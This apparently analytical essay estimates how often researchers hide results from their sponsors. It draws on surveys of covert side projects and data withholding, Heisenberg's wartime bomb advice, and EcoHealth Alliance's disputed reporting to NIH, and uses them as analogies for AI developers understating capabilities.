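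*Going Underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal, 2014) studied one large multinational in more depth. Its scientists had to declare how they spent their time, and managers audited the declarations. Staff described their unofficial projects in interviews but were reluctant to report them in a company-supported survey, for fear that senior managers would find out and punish them. The researchers therefore made the survey anonymous. They sent it to all 600 senior scientists and engineers on the company's technical career ladder, received 408 replies and analysed 238. Respondents recalled, three years later, spending an average of 14% of a typical week in 2007 on unofficial side projects.

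The company had not known this, according to Imperial College Business School's *Multinationals are rich in R&D talent*. So managers who were checking timesheets had not noticed how senior technical staff spent roughly a seventh of their time.

A more recent survey at the carmaker Ford produced the highest figure. Utrecht University's *Underground innovation* reports that 45% of the research and development staff who replied had worked between 2018 and 2021 on projects that management had not commissioned. Ford funded the research. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *New MIT SMR research details how managers can and must mine underground innovation* (2023), 929 of a possible 3,703 staff replied. If none of those who didn't reply had such a project, the share would be 11%.

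Much of the gap between 5% and 45% probably comes from different definitions. Augsdörfer looked for covert work, while the Ford figure covers any work without a formal commission, which supervisors sometimes partly knew about and allowed to continue.

Bootleggers mostly hide an idea while it is weak and reveal it once it works. They expect managers to cancel an unproven project, so they collect data first. One senior developer at the multinational said of telling management too early, "Otherwise, all you get is pain." An AI developer that understates its model's capabilities is instead hiding a success. Bootlegging is therefore good evidence that staff can hide substantial work from their supervisors, even under audit, but weaker evidence that they would hide a strong result.

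Some successes stay hidden, though often nobody planned to hide them. A trainee at Ford built an app that cut a test procedure from five hours to five minutes. He told nobody because he was only trying to solve his own problem, and a supervisor found out by noticing him on his phone. De Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann (2025), in *The nature of underground innovation*, found that employees who build something for their own use, or out of curiosity, do not actively spread it, so the company may never learn of it. An engineer at an AI laboratory who finds a much better way to get a model to write exploits could likewise fail to tell management.

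### Refusing other scientists

Surveys of data sharing among scientists are the least direct evidence, since a colleague at another university is not a sponsor and usually has no authority to demand anything. But they have the advantage of covering both those who request data and those who refuse it. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 US universities with the most NIH funding. Among geneticists who had asked other academics for data, materials or information behind published findings, 47% had been refused at least once in three years. According to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), only 12% of geneticists said they had refused anyone. When researchers repeated the survey with a new sample in 2013, the shares had not changed significantly.

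Younger scientists answered similarly. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, found that 23% had asked for material behind published research and not received it, and 7.9% had refused such a request.

The gap could arise without dishonesty, because one laboratory can refuse many people. If a popular laboratory turns away ten scientists, all ten can report a refusal, but only one scientist has refused. Some refusers may have denied it, but the gap doesn't show that three-quarters did. The same caution applies to fabrication. *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* cites a pooled analysis of 18 surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, while 14% knew a colleague who had. A department of 100 people with two fabricators,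 each known to seven different colleagues, would produce both figures if everyone answered honestly.

A more direct approach is to ask researchers for their data. *Data sharing statements* describes a test with 419 authors who had promised in clinical papers to share their data on request. Only 137 replied to the email. Of these, 43 were able or willing to share, 49 would do so under certain conditions and 26 refused. Only about one in ten of the 419 therefore agreed unconditionally. Most of the others never replied, and an author who ignores an email may be hiding something or may just be busy.

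Researchers can also make it safer to confess by using the "unmatched count" technique. Half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I have left a test result out of a report to the board". Each person says only how many are true. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.15, then about 15% of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, though nobody has confessed individually. Times Higher Education's *Is there a problem with academic integrity?* notes that the method tends to draw more admissions than direct questions do.

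AI laboratories might have too few staff for a survey that compares answers from two halves of a sample. With 150 people in each half and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of one), the margin of error would be about plus or minus 23 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take roughly 3,000 people in each half, few of whom would ever have handled a report to the board.

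### Why exposed cases cannot give a rate

Without a good survey, people judge how common concealment is by the cases they have heard of. If outsiders know of ten concealed results among 1,000 projects, the true rate is 1% only when every concealment has been exposed. The true rate is the number of known cases per project divided by the share of concealments that get exposed.

| Share of concealments exposed | Concealments behind ten known cases | True rate among 1,000 projects |
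|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 1% |
| Half | 20 | 2% |
| One in five | 50 | 5% |
| One in twenty | 200 | 20% |
| One in fifty | 500 | 50% |

An observer can't tell from the ten cases which row applies. Arguments over particular cases matter much less than that question. If three of the ten turned out to be honest mistakes, the second row would fall from 2% to 1.4% and the fourth from 20% to 14%, so the fourth would still be ten times the second.

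The absence of known cases is weak evidence that concealment is rare, especially in an industry with few developers. Suppose ten of every 100 reports to sponsors conceal something, and each concealment independently has a 5% chance of being exposed. The chance that none of the ten is exposed is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Comparisons between organisations can mislead even more, because weak scrutiny may both encourage concealment and hide it. Resource's *Research bordering on, or crossing the edge* (2021) reports a survey of almost 7,000 Dutch researchers, which found that those who felt safe from scrutiny became sloppier. For example, a closely watched laboratory that concealed results in 2% of 1,000 projects and was caught half the time would have ten known cases. So would a barely watched laboratory that concealed results in 20% of 1,000 projects and was caught one time in twenty.

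Concealments also tend to come to light after a scandal. Once a company is in the news, journalists request documents, investigators take testimony, and former employees find someone who wants to listen. If this attention doubles the share of concealments exposed from 5% to 10%, 20 out of 200 will become known instead of 10, even though concealment is no more common.

The known cases are also unrepresentative, because they typically involve a person willing to talk or a document that leaked. AIWI has collected six named and 16 anonymous cases of AI insiders who raised concerns, but it can't include people who decided not to. A laboratory that avoided running a test leaves even less evidence, since there is no result to leak.

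### What range of belief the evidence allows

Any estimate for AI has to rely on data from these other fields, and it depends heavily on whether it counts people or reports. Most of the surveys ask whether a person did something at least once over several years. If a Norwegian researcher reports to a funder once a year, 4.4% over three years comes to about 1.5% per report. The American figure would give a rate several times higher.

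This number should probably be lower for concealed capabilities, because developers usually gain more by exaggerating and many of the scientists in these surveys were pleasing a funder rather than hiding anything from it. There are also reasons to raise it, since people under-report their own misconduct and AI involves far more money than a research grant.

Any estimate from 0.25% to 10% seems defensible for the probability that an AI developer conceals something in a single substantial report to a sponsor. An estimate of 20% or more would be right only if developers behaved much worse than scientists have admitted to behaving. That is possible, but the surveys don't support it.

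This range is almost useless for estimating whether a developer has *ever* concealed something. Across 20 such reports, if each carries the same independent risk, a 0.25% risk per report gives a 5% chance of at least one concealment, while a 10% risk gives an 88% chance. The upper figure would be lower if a few developers did most of the concealing. The evidence therefore fits both the view that most frontier laboratories have hidden a capability from a sponsor at least once and the view that hardly any have.

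The evidence is a better guide to which forms of concealment to expect. In the Norwegian survey, 0.2% of researchers admitted to fabricating data and 0.3% to falsifying it, but about 40% admitted to at least one of nine milder practices. People seem far more willing to engage in these milder practices than to lie outright. If AI developers are similar, they should rarely make false statements to a board, but should considerably more often run tests with weak elicitation or deliver results after the board has voted.

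## Did German physicists understate the atomic bomb to their own government?

Werner Heisenberg, the intellectual leader of Germany's wartime uranium research, is the best-known scientist accused of hiding a weapon's feasibility from the state that paid him. In 1942 he told officials that an atomic bomb was possible but years away, and they did not try to build one. Some writers later credited him with discouraging the officials on purpose. Others think he got the physics wrong, or that his advice was sound.

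A bomb needs material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. Uranium-235 does this, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The alternative is plutonium, then called element 94, which forms inside a nuclear reactor and is easier to extract chemically. Either way, the bomb needs at least a *critical mass*, because in a smaller lump too many neutrons escape through the surface for the chain reaction to keep going.

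### What officials heard in 1942

Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, took over the uranium project in September 1939. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the regime ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army then decided to give up the project, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). The physicists needed a new sponsor, and the Education Ministry was preparing to take over.

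On 26 February 1942 Heisenberg lectured to senior officials in a series sponsored by the ministry. The text survives, and its English title is *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*. He told them that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of "unimaginable force", though very hard to obtain. He added that a working reactor would also produce element 94, which was very probably just as powerful and much easier to obtain. He also mentioned reactors for ships and submarines, and said that the work could not have advanced without the army's generous support. He did not say when a bomb might be ready or how much material it would need.

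A physicist trying to hide that a bomb was possible would hardly have given this lecture. Heisenberg later recalled that he and his colleagues had convinced the education minister, Bernhard Rust, that they had "absolutely definite proof that it could be done", and he said that large funds followed.

On 4 June Heisenberg spoke to Albert Speer, the minister in charge of war production, and a group of military commanders. The researchers said they could not build a bomb in less than three to five years with the resources they had, according to GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents. For the discussion around the talk, historians rely on later recollections, including the one Heisenberg gave Joseph Ermenc, an American professor, in 1967 (*Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*). He remembered saying that a bomb would take about five years or more. He estimated that Germany needed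 one to three years to make enough heavy water for a reactor and another three to make enough plutonium.

Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked how quickly the Americans could build an atomic bomb. Heisenberg said the physicists told Milch that it would be the summer of 1944 at the earliest, although among themselves they expected the Americans to need three or four years. They shortened the estimate so that nobody could accuse them of giving no warning if an American bomb fell on Germany. By his own account, then, Heisenberg misreported one estimate to his sponsors by making the bomb sound closer than he believed it was.

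The physicists also asked for so little money that Speer concluded the work could not be important. Heisenberg told Ermenc that this was deliberate, because he wanted enough to continue with the reactor but not so much that somebody would order a bomb. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole wartime nuclear programme, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

Heisenberg gave several reasons. He said the group did not want to get into "this bomb business", but that he would not like to idealise this, because they were also thinking of their own safety. If thousands of people had worked on a bomb and produced nothing, the physicists would have suffered for it. They also wanted to keep control of the research, which they expected to lose if the state began a large project. A developer with no moral objection to a weapon could have had both worries.

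Speer may also have played down the bomb. Heisenberg recalled reading a magazine interview in which Speer said he had waited about two weeks before mentioning the matter to Hitler, and had then done so casually, so that Hitler would not demand an immediate effort. Heisenberg's memory of an article is weak evidence, but if it is right, Hitler would have heard a muted version however frank Heisenberg had been with Speer.

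Heisenberg did not admit to understating the bomb's prospects. He said he could give the five-year estimate "with the best conscience in the world", and his own figures support it. He described steering a sponsor with true statements and a small request. He was also speaking 25 years later, when it was much more comfortable to have avoided building a bomb for the Nazis than to have failed to build one.

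### Farm Hall and the critical mass

Evidence from much closer to the events comes from Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where the British held ten German scientists from July 1945 to January 1946 and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. On 6 August the scientists learned that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

Bernstein and Cassidy print the key exchanges in *Bomb Apologetics*. At first Heisenberg suspected a bluff. He could believe the Americans had ten tons of slightly enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235. Otto Hahn, the chemist who had co-discovered fission, asked why Heisenberg used to tell him 50 kilograms would be enough. Heisenberg said he would rather not commit himself.

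Late that evening, after the BBC had confirmed the news, Hahn asked how much uranium-235 the bomb needed. Heisenberg replied that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed that anyone could obtain it pure. He then made an estimate:

1. A large explosion requires about 10²⁴ atoms to split. If each fission releases two neutrons, the number doubles every generation, and 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴, so the reaction takes 80 generations.
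2. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres before it splits another atom, and then the next neutron sets off in a random direction. After 80 random steps, the typical distance from the start is 6 × √80, or about 54 centimetres.
3. The bomb must therefore be a sphere with a radius of 54 centimetres, which he said would weigh "about a ton".

The arithmetic in the last step is wrong, since a uranium sphere of that size weighs about 13 tons. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that no bomber of the time could have carried it. The method is also wrong, because it gives a sphere large enough to contain the whole 80-step walk. A bomb can lose many of its neutrons and still explode, as long as each generation of neutrons inside it is larger than the last. That requires a radius of roughly one step.

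On 14 August Heisenberg gave the other prisoners a lecture in which he calculated the radius properly and got 6.2 centimetres. A sphere that size would weigh about 19 kilograms, less than a six-hundredth of the weight of the earlier one.

If Heisenberg had believed throughout the war that a bomb needed tons of material, he had nothing to conceal. Plutonium would have looked hopeless as well. Popp and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a 100-megawatt reactor makes about 75 grams of plutonium a day. At that rate, it would take about 80 days to make enough for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, but more than 36 years to make a ton. Germany had no working reactor of any size in 1942. A physicist who believed a bomb needed tons of material and told Speer that it was some years off would, if anything, have been exaggerating its prospects.

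However, several pieces of evidence suggest he had a much smaller figure in mind during the war. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) collects most of them.

| When | Amount needed | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 | A few kilograms | Manfred von Ardenne, a physicist, recalling what Heisenberg and Hahn had told him |
| February 1942 | 10 to 100 kilograms | A surviving report to Army Ordnance that does not name its author |
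| June 1942 | "About the size of a pineapple" | Later recollections of Heisenberg's reply to Milch |
| During the war | 50 kilograms | Hahn, reminding Heisenberg on 6 August 1945 |
| 6 August 1945 | "About a ton" (properly 13 tons) | Heisenberg, in the Farm Hall transcripts |
| 14 August 1945 | 6.2 centimetres in radius, or about 19 kilograms | Heisenberg's lecture at Farm Hall |

Meyer and Schwarz conclude that Heisenberg knew the right range for the critical mass and deliberately gave Hahn an inflated figure. They suggest that he feared eavesdroppers and hoped to use Germany's supposed lead in reactors as a bargaining chip with the Allies. This seems unlikely, because when a colleague wondered about microphones in July, Heisenberg laughed and said that the British were too old-fashioned for such methods. A false critical mass would also have hidden nothing from people who had just built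 the bomb. Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to suppose that he understood more than he told Hahn.

Heisenberg may have guessed or picked up a number in the tens of kilograms without ever deriving it. He would then have had nothing to check his improvised answer against when Hahn pressed him. This explanation is simpler and fits all the figures. Meyer and Schwarz concede that there is no hard evidence he did the full calculation during the war.

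The 1942 report matters more to the charge of concealment than how good Heisenberg's memory was. It gave the army a figure of 10 to 100 kilograms for the critical mass four months before the meeting with Speer. Whether or not Speer read it, the physicists had not kept the figure from the government.

### Did he discourage the bomb deliberately?

Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg deliberately discouraged the bomb project. In *Heisenberg's War* (1993), he wrote that Heisenberg did not simply let the project die: "He killed it." In The New York Review of Books, he argued that Heisenberg persuaded officials that a bomb was too big, too expensive and too uncertain for Germany in wartime. The small request for money supports his argument. So does Heisenberg's blocking of plans to move a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, from Copenhagen to Germany. Popp and colleagues note that the cyclotron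 would have been suitable for making and studying small samples of plutonium.

The February lecture is hard to reconcile with sabotage. In a reply to Powers, Bernstein quoted its passage on element 94, which said that a reactor offered an easier way to a bomb. Few officials could have known this, so a saboteur could have left it out. Heisenberg's close colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had also volunteered the idea of a reactor-made explosive to Army Ordnance in 1940.

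At Farm Hall, von Weizsäcker said the physicists had not wanted to build the bomb "on principle". Hahn said at once that he did not believe it. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022), another prisoner, Erich Bagge, called the claim absurd and said it might be true of von Weizsäcker but not of everyone. Max von Laue, who had done no work on fission, wrote in 1959 that the prisoners had developed this version of events while talking over meals after Hiroshima, and that he had not heard anyone raise an ethical point.

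Heisenberg was more guarded than von Weizsäcker. He said he had been glad at heart to be working on a reactor rather than a bomb, but also that the group would not have had "the moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. That suggests he was afraid of promising too much, which was also part of his explanation in 1967.

The transcripts are incomplete because the British transcribed only what interested them and reused the recording discs. They kept most of the transcribed text only in English translation. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) adds that the scientists may have known about the microphones and were already thinking about how the German public and the world would judge them.

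Historians hoped for better evidence from Niels Bohr, the Danish mentor whom Heisenberg visited in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Bohr later read Heisenberg's account of the meeting in a book and drafted several replies, but never sent them. His family released eleven documents in 2002 to prevent misunderstandings about their contents (Aaserud, 2002, *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting*). In a draft letter to Heisenberg, Bohr wrote that the conversation had left him with the "firm impression" that Germany, under Heisenberg's leadership, was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons.

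If Bohr remembered correctly, Heisenberg did not present himself that autumn as holding back a bomb. But Aaserud, who directed the Bohr archive, warned that Bohr wrote the documents at least sixteen years after the meeting, as Physics World reported. Gottstein (2002), in *New insights?*, considers the two men's accounts compatible. Powers could also reply that, in his account, the discouragement came in the months after Copenhagen. The documents weaken Heisenberg's account of one conversation, but they contain nothing about what he told Speer.

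### Was it error, or good advice?

Paul Lawrence Rose took nearly the opposite view to Powers. He argued in 1998 that Heisenberg would certainly have produced a bomb if he could have, and that he had misunderstood the critical mass since 1940. Rose's best evidence is the "about a ton" calculation. But he also traced the mistake to a formula in Heisenberg's 1939 report to the army, and Meyer and Schwarz show that Rose misread it. The formula compares the neutrons leaving the uranium with those entering from a test source. Rose took the second number to mean neutrons produced inside the uranium, so he wrongly concluded that Heisenberg had made a mistake there.

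Jeremy Bernstein believes that Heisenberg could have calculated the critical mass but never did, and that he did not understand bomb physics in any depth. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb, agreed that Heisenberg lacked critical information but judged him more kindly. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports that Bethe took this ignorance as proof that Heisenberg had not been working on a bomb, since he could have worked out the missing information if he had tried.

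Mark Walker, whose 1989 history remains the standard account, puts less weight on the physics. He found that both officials and scientists thought nuclear weapons could not be ready in time for a war they expected to be short, and that the scientists did not conspire to keep the bomb from Hitler. David Cassidy, Heisenberg's biographer, holds a similar view but gives more weight to technical misjudgment in his article with Bernstein. They conclude that the Germans thought a wartime bomb unfeasible partly for sound economic reasons and partly because they overestimated some of the technical difficulties.

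American experience suggests that the economic reasons were enough. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion, which Popp and colleagues put at three times the cost of the V-2 programme. They think a German uranium bomb was out of reach. A few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if a crash project had begun by about mid-1940, two years before Heisenberg met Speer. An honest adviser who understood the bomb perfectly would therefore have told Speer much the same as Heisenberg did, or been more pessimistic.

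The best reason to doubt that Heisenberg understated the bomb's feasibility is that his timescale was about right. He may have been pleased to give discouraging advice, and he probably asked for less money than he could have had, but nothing from 1942 suggests that he privately believed in a shorter timescale.

Popp and colleagues still disagree with Walker, who thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. They reply that the scientists "neither tried nor failed", because nobody in the project worked out how a bomb would function. In Britain, two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had done the essential theory in a few days in 1940 without any official request. The German government never had a paper like theirs on which to base a decision.

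This gap could be a form of concealment in which the physicists avoided looking and so had no result to report. It could also reflect an ordinary division of labour, since the army had asked Heisenberg for a theory of reactors and never asked anyone for a theory of the bomb. Popp and colleagues wonder whether the physicists were wary of a brutal regime, but say the answer is unknowable.

### A clearer act of disloyalty

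Fritz Houtermans's action against the German state is much harder to explain innocently. Houtermans, a physicist, had been imprisoned by the Soviets and the Gestapo before he found work in von Ardenne's private laboratory in Berlin, outside the main uranium project. In early 1941 he sent a warning through Fritz Reiche, a Jewish colleague about to escape to the United States, that German physicists under Heisenberg were working on a uranium bomb and that the Americans should hurry. Rudolf Ladenburg, a physicist at Princeton, passed the warning to the head of the US government's uranium committee that April.

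In August 1941 Houtermans wrote a report in Berlin that proposed element 94 as a bomb material and outlined a reactor to produce it, so he did not keep the physics from his own side. He betrayed his government by telling its enemies what it was doing, for which he could have been executed. Miscalculation or excessive caution cannot explain such a message, so historians know whose side he was on.

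The message also said that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work because he feared what would happen if it succeeded. This is valuable support for Powers because it dates from four years before the prisoners at Farm Hall had any reason to invent such a story. But it was Houtermans's impression, which Reiche carried abroad in his memory and a third man wrote down. It also conflicts with the impression Bohr said he formed a few months later.

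### Three beliefs behind the same report

Speer could not have known from a physicist's report alone whether he was being deliberately misled. A physicist who wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler could have told him that a bomb was possible in principle, that it would take years, and that a modest budget would do for now. A physicist who thought the bomb needed tons of uranium could have given the same report, as could one who had correctly judged the industrial effort. Whether the first physicist would have been right to mislead his government is a separate question.

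Speer could have learned more by asking for the calculations behind the estimate. If a physicist had answered "about a ton", any competent rival would have found the error in his calculations. But asking would have done little to distinguish a saboteur from an honest sceptic, because the true figures were discouraging enough that a scientist who wanted to put Speer off had no need to falsify anything.

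Only evidence of what Heisenberg believed before he spoke could distinguish between those two possibilities, such as a private wartime estimate that was much more hopeful than the one he gave. No such document has been found. Historians have argued over the British record of the scientists' private conversations at Farm Hall since its release in 1992, and few sponsors will ever have as good a record of their own scientists' conversations.

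## What happened when biologists did not tell their funders about riskier results?

In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) required a grant holder to report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. Speer had no agreed measure like this for checking what the physicists told him. In 2021 NIH accused the grant holder of failing to report such a result. The grant holder replied that it had reported the result, and that the virus's growth had not exceeded the tenfold limit.

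EcoHealth Alliance was a New York non-profit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people. In 2014 it won a five-year grant from NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, to study bat coronaviruses. It passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which did the genetic experiments. Under NIH's rules, EcoHealth was responsible for both organisations' work.

### A tenfold limit on growth

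The Wuhan scientists made hybrid viruses, called chimeras, by replacing the spike of a natural bat coronavirus named WIV1 with the spike of a related virus. The spike is the protein a coronavirus uses to enter cells. In its annual report of May 2016, EcoHealth mentioned plans for more of this work. At the time, the government had paused funding for new gain-of-function research, meaning experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIAID asked whether the pause covered EcoHealth's plans.

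EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, argued that it did not. EcoHealth offered to stop and tell NIAID if a chimera grew much better than expected. NIAID let the work proceed and made the offer a condition of the grant. *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, reproduces the condition. The limit was growth "greater than 1 log over the parental backbone strain", meaning more than ten times as much.

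Daszak's letter cited a paper but left out an important finding from it, according to a May 2024 staff report by Select Subcommittee Democrats, the minority on the House panel that investigated the pandemic. Other researchers had put the spike of a bat virus called SHC014 onto a SARS virus adapted to mice. The hybrid did more harm than the same virus with a natural SARS spike. Daszak had said publicly in 2015 that this work made SHC014 "a clear and present danger", and EcoHealth planned to use the same spike.

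This is the closest the case comes to understating, because he had described the risk more strongly to the public than to his funder. But NIAID could have read the paper. NIAID staff also thought the right comparison was with the complete mouse-adapted SARS virus, which was more harmful than the hybrid.

### The mouse experiment

The disputed result first appears in Daszak's *Year 4 Report* (2021), which EcoHealth sent to NIH in April 2018 and which became public three years later. The Wuhan scientists infected mice that carried the human version of ACE2, the receptor SARS-like viruses attach to. Some mice got WIV1 and others got one of three chimeras. Mice infected with the SHC014 chimera lost about 20% of their body weight by the sixth day. Two and four days after infection, the lungs of mice given any chimera contained more than a million copies of the viral genome per gram, significantly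 more than the lungs of mice given WIV1.

The passage does not give the size of the difference or mention the one-log limit, so NIAID's staff had to work out the ratio from a chart. According to the Democrats' report, the chart shows a gap of more than one log on days 2, 4 and 6. Kim (2021), in *What's going on with EcoHealth Alliance, the NIH and coronavirus research?*, put the viral load at 1,000 to 10,000 times the parent virus's.

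EcoHealth's fifth-year report was due by the end of September 2019, but NIH received it on 3 August 2021. In one experiment it described, five of the seven mice infected with WIV1 survived for 14 days, compared with two of the eight infected with the SHC014 chimera. If the two viruses were equally deadly, there would be a 13% chance of a gap at least that large (Fisher's exact test), so the deaths alone are weak evidence that the chimera was deadlier. But the limit concerned viral growth, and NIH concluded that another chart in the report possibly showed an increase of more than one log (tenfold).

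In October 2021 NIH (2021) wrote to Congress that EcoHealth had "failed to report this finding right away", as the grant required. NIH also explained in the letter that the viruses in the experiment were genetically far too distant from SARS-CoV-2 to have become it. All the scientists who spoke to The Intercept (2021) agreed that the experiment could not have directly started the pandemic.

The wording of the condition changed during the grant, which complicates the question of what EcoHealth owed NIH and when.

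| Grant year | Condition in the award notice | What the annual report contained |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 (2016–17) | Stop and hand over the data if a chimera grows more than one log better than its parental backbone | Growth of the chimeras, but not of the parent |
| Year 4 (2017–18) | None, because NIAID left it out by mistake | The mouse experiment, with virus levels in the lungs |
| Year 5 (2018–19) | Notify NIAID immediately if a virus grows more than one log better than "wild type strains" | Mouse deaths and virus levels in the brain, nearly two years late |

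### EcoHealth's reply

EcoHealth's main defence is that it had already told NIH. Daszak maintained that the charts in the two reports came from a single experiment, which he had reported in April 2018. He emailed that report to NIAID and asked for a call to discuss it, and the call took place in July. EcoHealth says that nobody at NIH commented on the result until well after April 2020.

The Year 4 report partly supports this account. It describes a two-week experiment but charts only six days of weight loss, so the scientists could have analysed the remaining data later. But the Year 5 report stated that "we continued with in vivo infection experiments". Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher, told the House panel that there were almost certainly two experiments, and NIH's experts also thought this more likely than not. Daszak's only source for the account was a verbal assurance that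 the Wuhan institute gave him after the pandemic began.

The laboratory notebooks could have settled this. NIH asked for them in November 2021 and again in January 2022, when it quoted EcoHealth's answer that the Wuhan institute had created and kept them (NIH, 2022). EcoHealth forwarded the request to the institute and never received a reply. It complains that NIH asked 18 months after telling it to stop paying the institute, when political tension had cut off communication between EcoHealth and the institute. That is a fair explanation for the institute's silence, but EcoHealth had also failed to include the required right of access to records in their agreement.

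If Daszak was right about the date, the experiment took place under the award notice that omitted the condition. HHS maintains that the condition applied throughout. EcoHealth also argued that the notice did not contain the phrase "immediately notify". This is true of the 2016 wording, which required EcoHealth to stop and provide the data, but the 2018 wording did require it to notify NIAID immediately.

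EcoHealth also argues that the virus never crossed the limit. In its reply to auditors, it said that virologists normally measure growth by *titre*, the concentration of virus that can still infect cells. The Wuhan scientists had counted genome copies, which include dead and incomplete viruses. EcoHealth added that the difference in growth was temporary, since all the viruses had reached similar levels by the end of the experiment.

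NIAID staff accepted the second point when the House panel interviewed them, but Baric, who had first proposed the one-log rule for his own grant, disagreed. He testified that the growth would have alarmed him, especially alongside the weight loss, and that he would have stopped the experiment and told NIH at once. His reading fits the text better, because the condition made no exception for temporary differences.

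### Was the late report concealment?

EcoHealth's explanation for the missing fifth-year report is much weaker. EcoHealth said that it had uploaded the report in July 2019 but that NIH's computer system then locked it out. NIH's logs show no lockout, and they show EcoHealth using the system on 72 days over the next two years without submitting the report. In September 2019 Daszak wrote to colleagues that he still had to send the report. In an October 2021 email he gave a different explanation, that "when it was re-funded, we assumed we didn't need to".

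These contradictions damage his credibility, but they are not evidence that he delayed the report because of the mice. A group that wanted to hide the SHC014 chimera probably would not have sent NIH the weight-loss and lung data on it in 2018. The simplest explanation is that EcoHealth neglected a report that nobody was asking for and later gave a false excuse.

The delay still deprived NIH of information. NIAID renewed the grant on 24 July 2019, and the renewal application contained the Year 4 chimera results but not those in the fifth-year report. That report was not due until two months later, so sending it on time would not have affected the renewal. An immediate notice could have, because the fifth year ended on 31 May, nearly two months before the renewal. The renewed grant also dropped the one-log condition because NIAID had decided that the new work did not need it.

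### The audit and the debarment

In January 2023 the HHS Office of Inspector General faulted both NIH and EcoHealth in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). It found that NIH should have asked for the missing report within 30 days of its deadline but did not do so until July 2021. NIH had also never defined "immediate notification". The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report does not count as immediate, but they did not judge whether the virus had crossed the limit. They also found $89,171 in improper spending. EcoHealth repaid the money but disputed some of the amount.

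HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding on 15 May 2024 and proposed a longer ban, giving its reasons in its *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024). In January 2025, HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) excluded the organisation for five years. The grounds included the failure to give immediate notice, the late report, the claim of a single experiment, the missing notebooks and the story about the lockout. EcoHealth's board had dismissed Daszak that month and promised to do no more research on recombinant viruses, which include chimeras, but HHS decided that these changes came too late to be believable.

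HHS said only that the growth was "possibly" above one log, so the scientific question remains open and the ban rests mostly on how EcoHealth reported and explained its work.

### What a numerical limit needs

A funder can apply a one-log limit only if it knows the growth of both viruses. EcoHealth's third-year report gave the chimeras' growth but left out WIV1's. The missing curve appeared in a paper that a journal had received two months before the report, and it showed that no chimera had crossed the limit. EcoHealth had no bad result to hide in that case, but NIAID could not have checked compliance from the report. Six weeks later, NIAID issued the next award, which did not include the condition.

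Whether a virus exceeds the limit can also depend on how it is measured. Suppose some mice have 5 million genome copies of a chimera per gram of lung, and others have 200,000 copies of its parent. The ratio is 25, or 1.4 logs, which is over the limit. If one in 50 of the chimera's copies can infect a cell and one in ten of the parent's can, the titres of infectious virus are 100,000 and 20,000, and the ratio is five, which is under the limit. EcoHealth's objection to using genome copies was therefore reasonable in principle, but it had accepted those measurements from Wuhan and sent them to NIH as evidence of what the viruses did. The Democrats' report warns that a grant holder could escape any limit by measuring badly if it can reject its own method afterwards.

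The condition also has to specify in advance which days' measurements count. Suppose a chimera truly grows five times as well as its parent, and measurements typically err by a factor of two (a standard deviation of 0.3 logs). A single measurement has about a 16% chance of showing more than a tenfold difference. With four independent measurements on different days, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. A rule that counts any day will therefore produce false alarms, but a rule that counts only the last day would miss a virus that grows dangerously fast and then subsides. It makes sense to count any day, since a false alarm leads only to an email and perhaps a short pause.

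Finally, somebody at the funder has to read the result. NIAID had the Year 4 chart for more than three years before NIH accused EcoHealth of breaking the rule. A NIAID officer told the House panel that "immediate" meant one or two business days, but the grant did not include that definition. After the audit, NIH agreed to define the term.

### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

A dispute in October 2022 also centered on the choice of comparison. Researchers at Boston University had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. In mice bred to be highly vulnerable, the hybrid killed 80% of those infected, while Omicron killed none and the early strain killed all.

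NIAID learned of the experiment from news coverage. Emily Erbelding, a senior official there, said the university had not described the work in its grant applications or made it clear in its progress reports. NIAID would have wanted to discuss the experiment beforehand, because the work might have needed review under the rules for enhanced pandemic pathogens.

The university said it had no duty to tell NIAID because it had paid for the experiment itself, and the federal grants the researchers acknowledged had supported only tools and equipment. It also denied any gain of function, since the hybrid was less deadly than the early strain, and pointed out that its own biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work.

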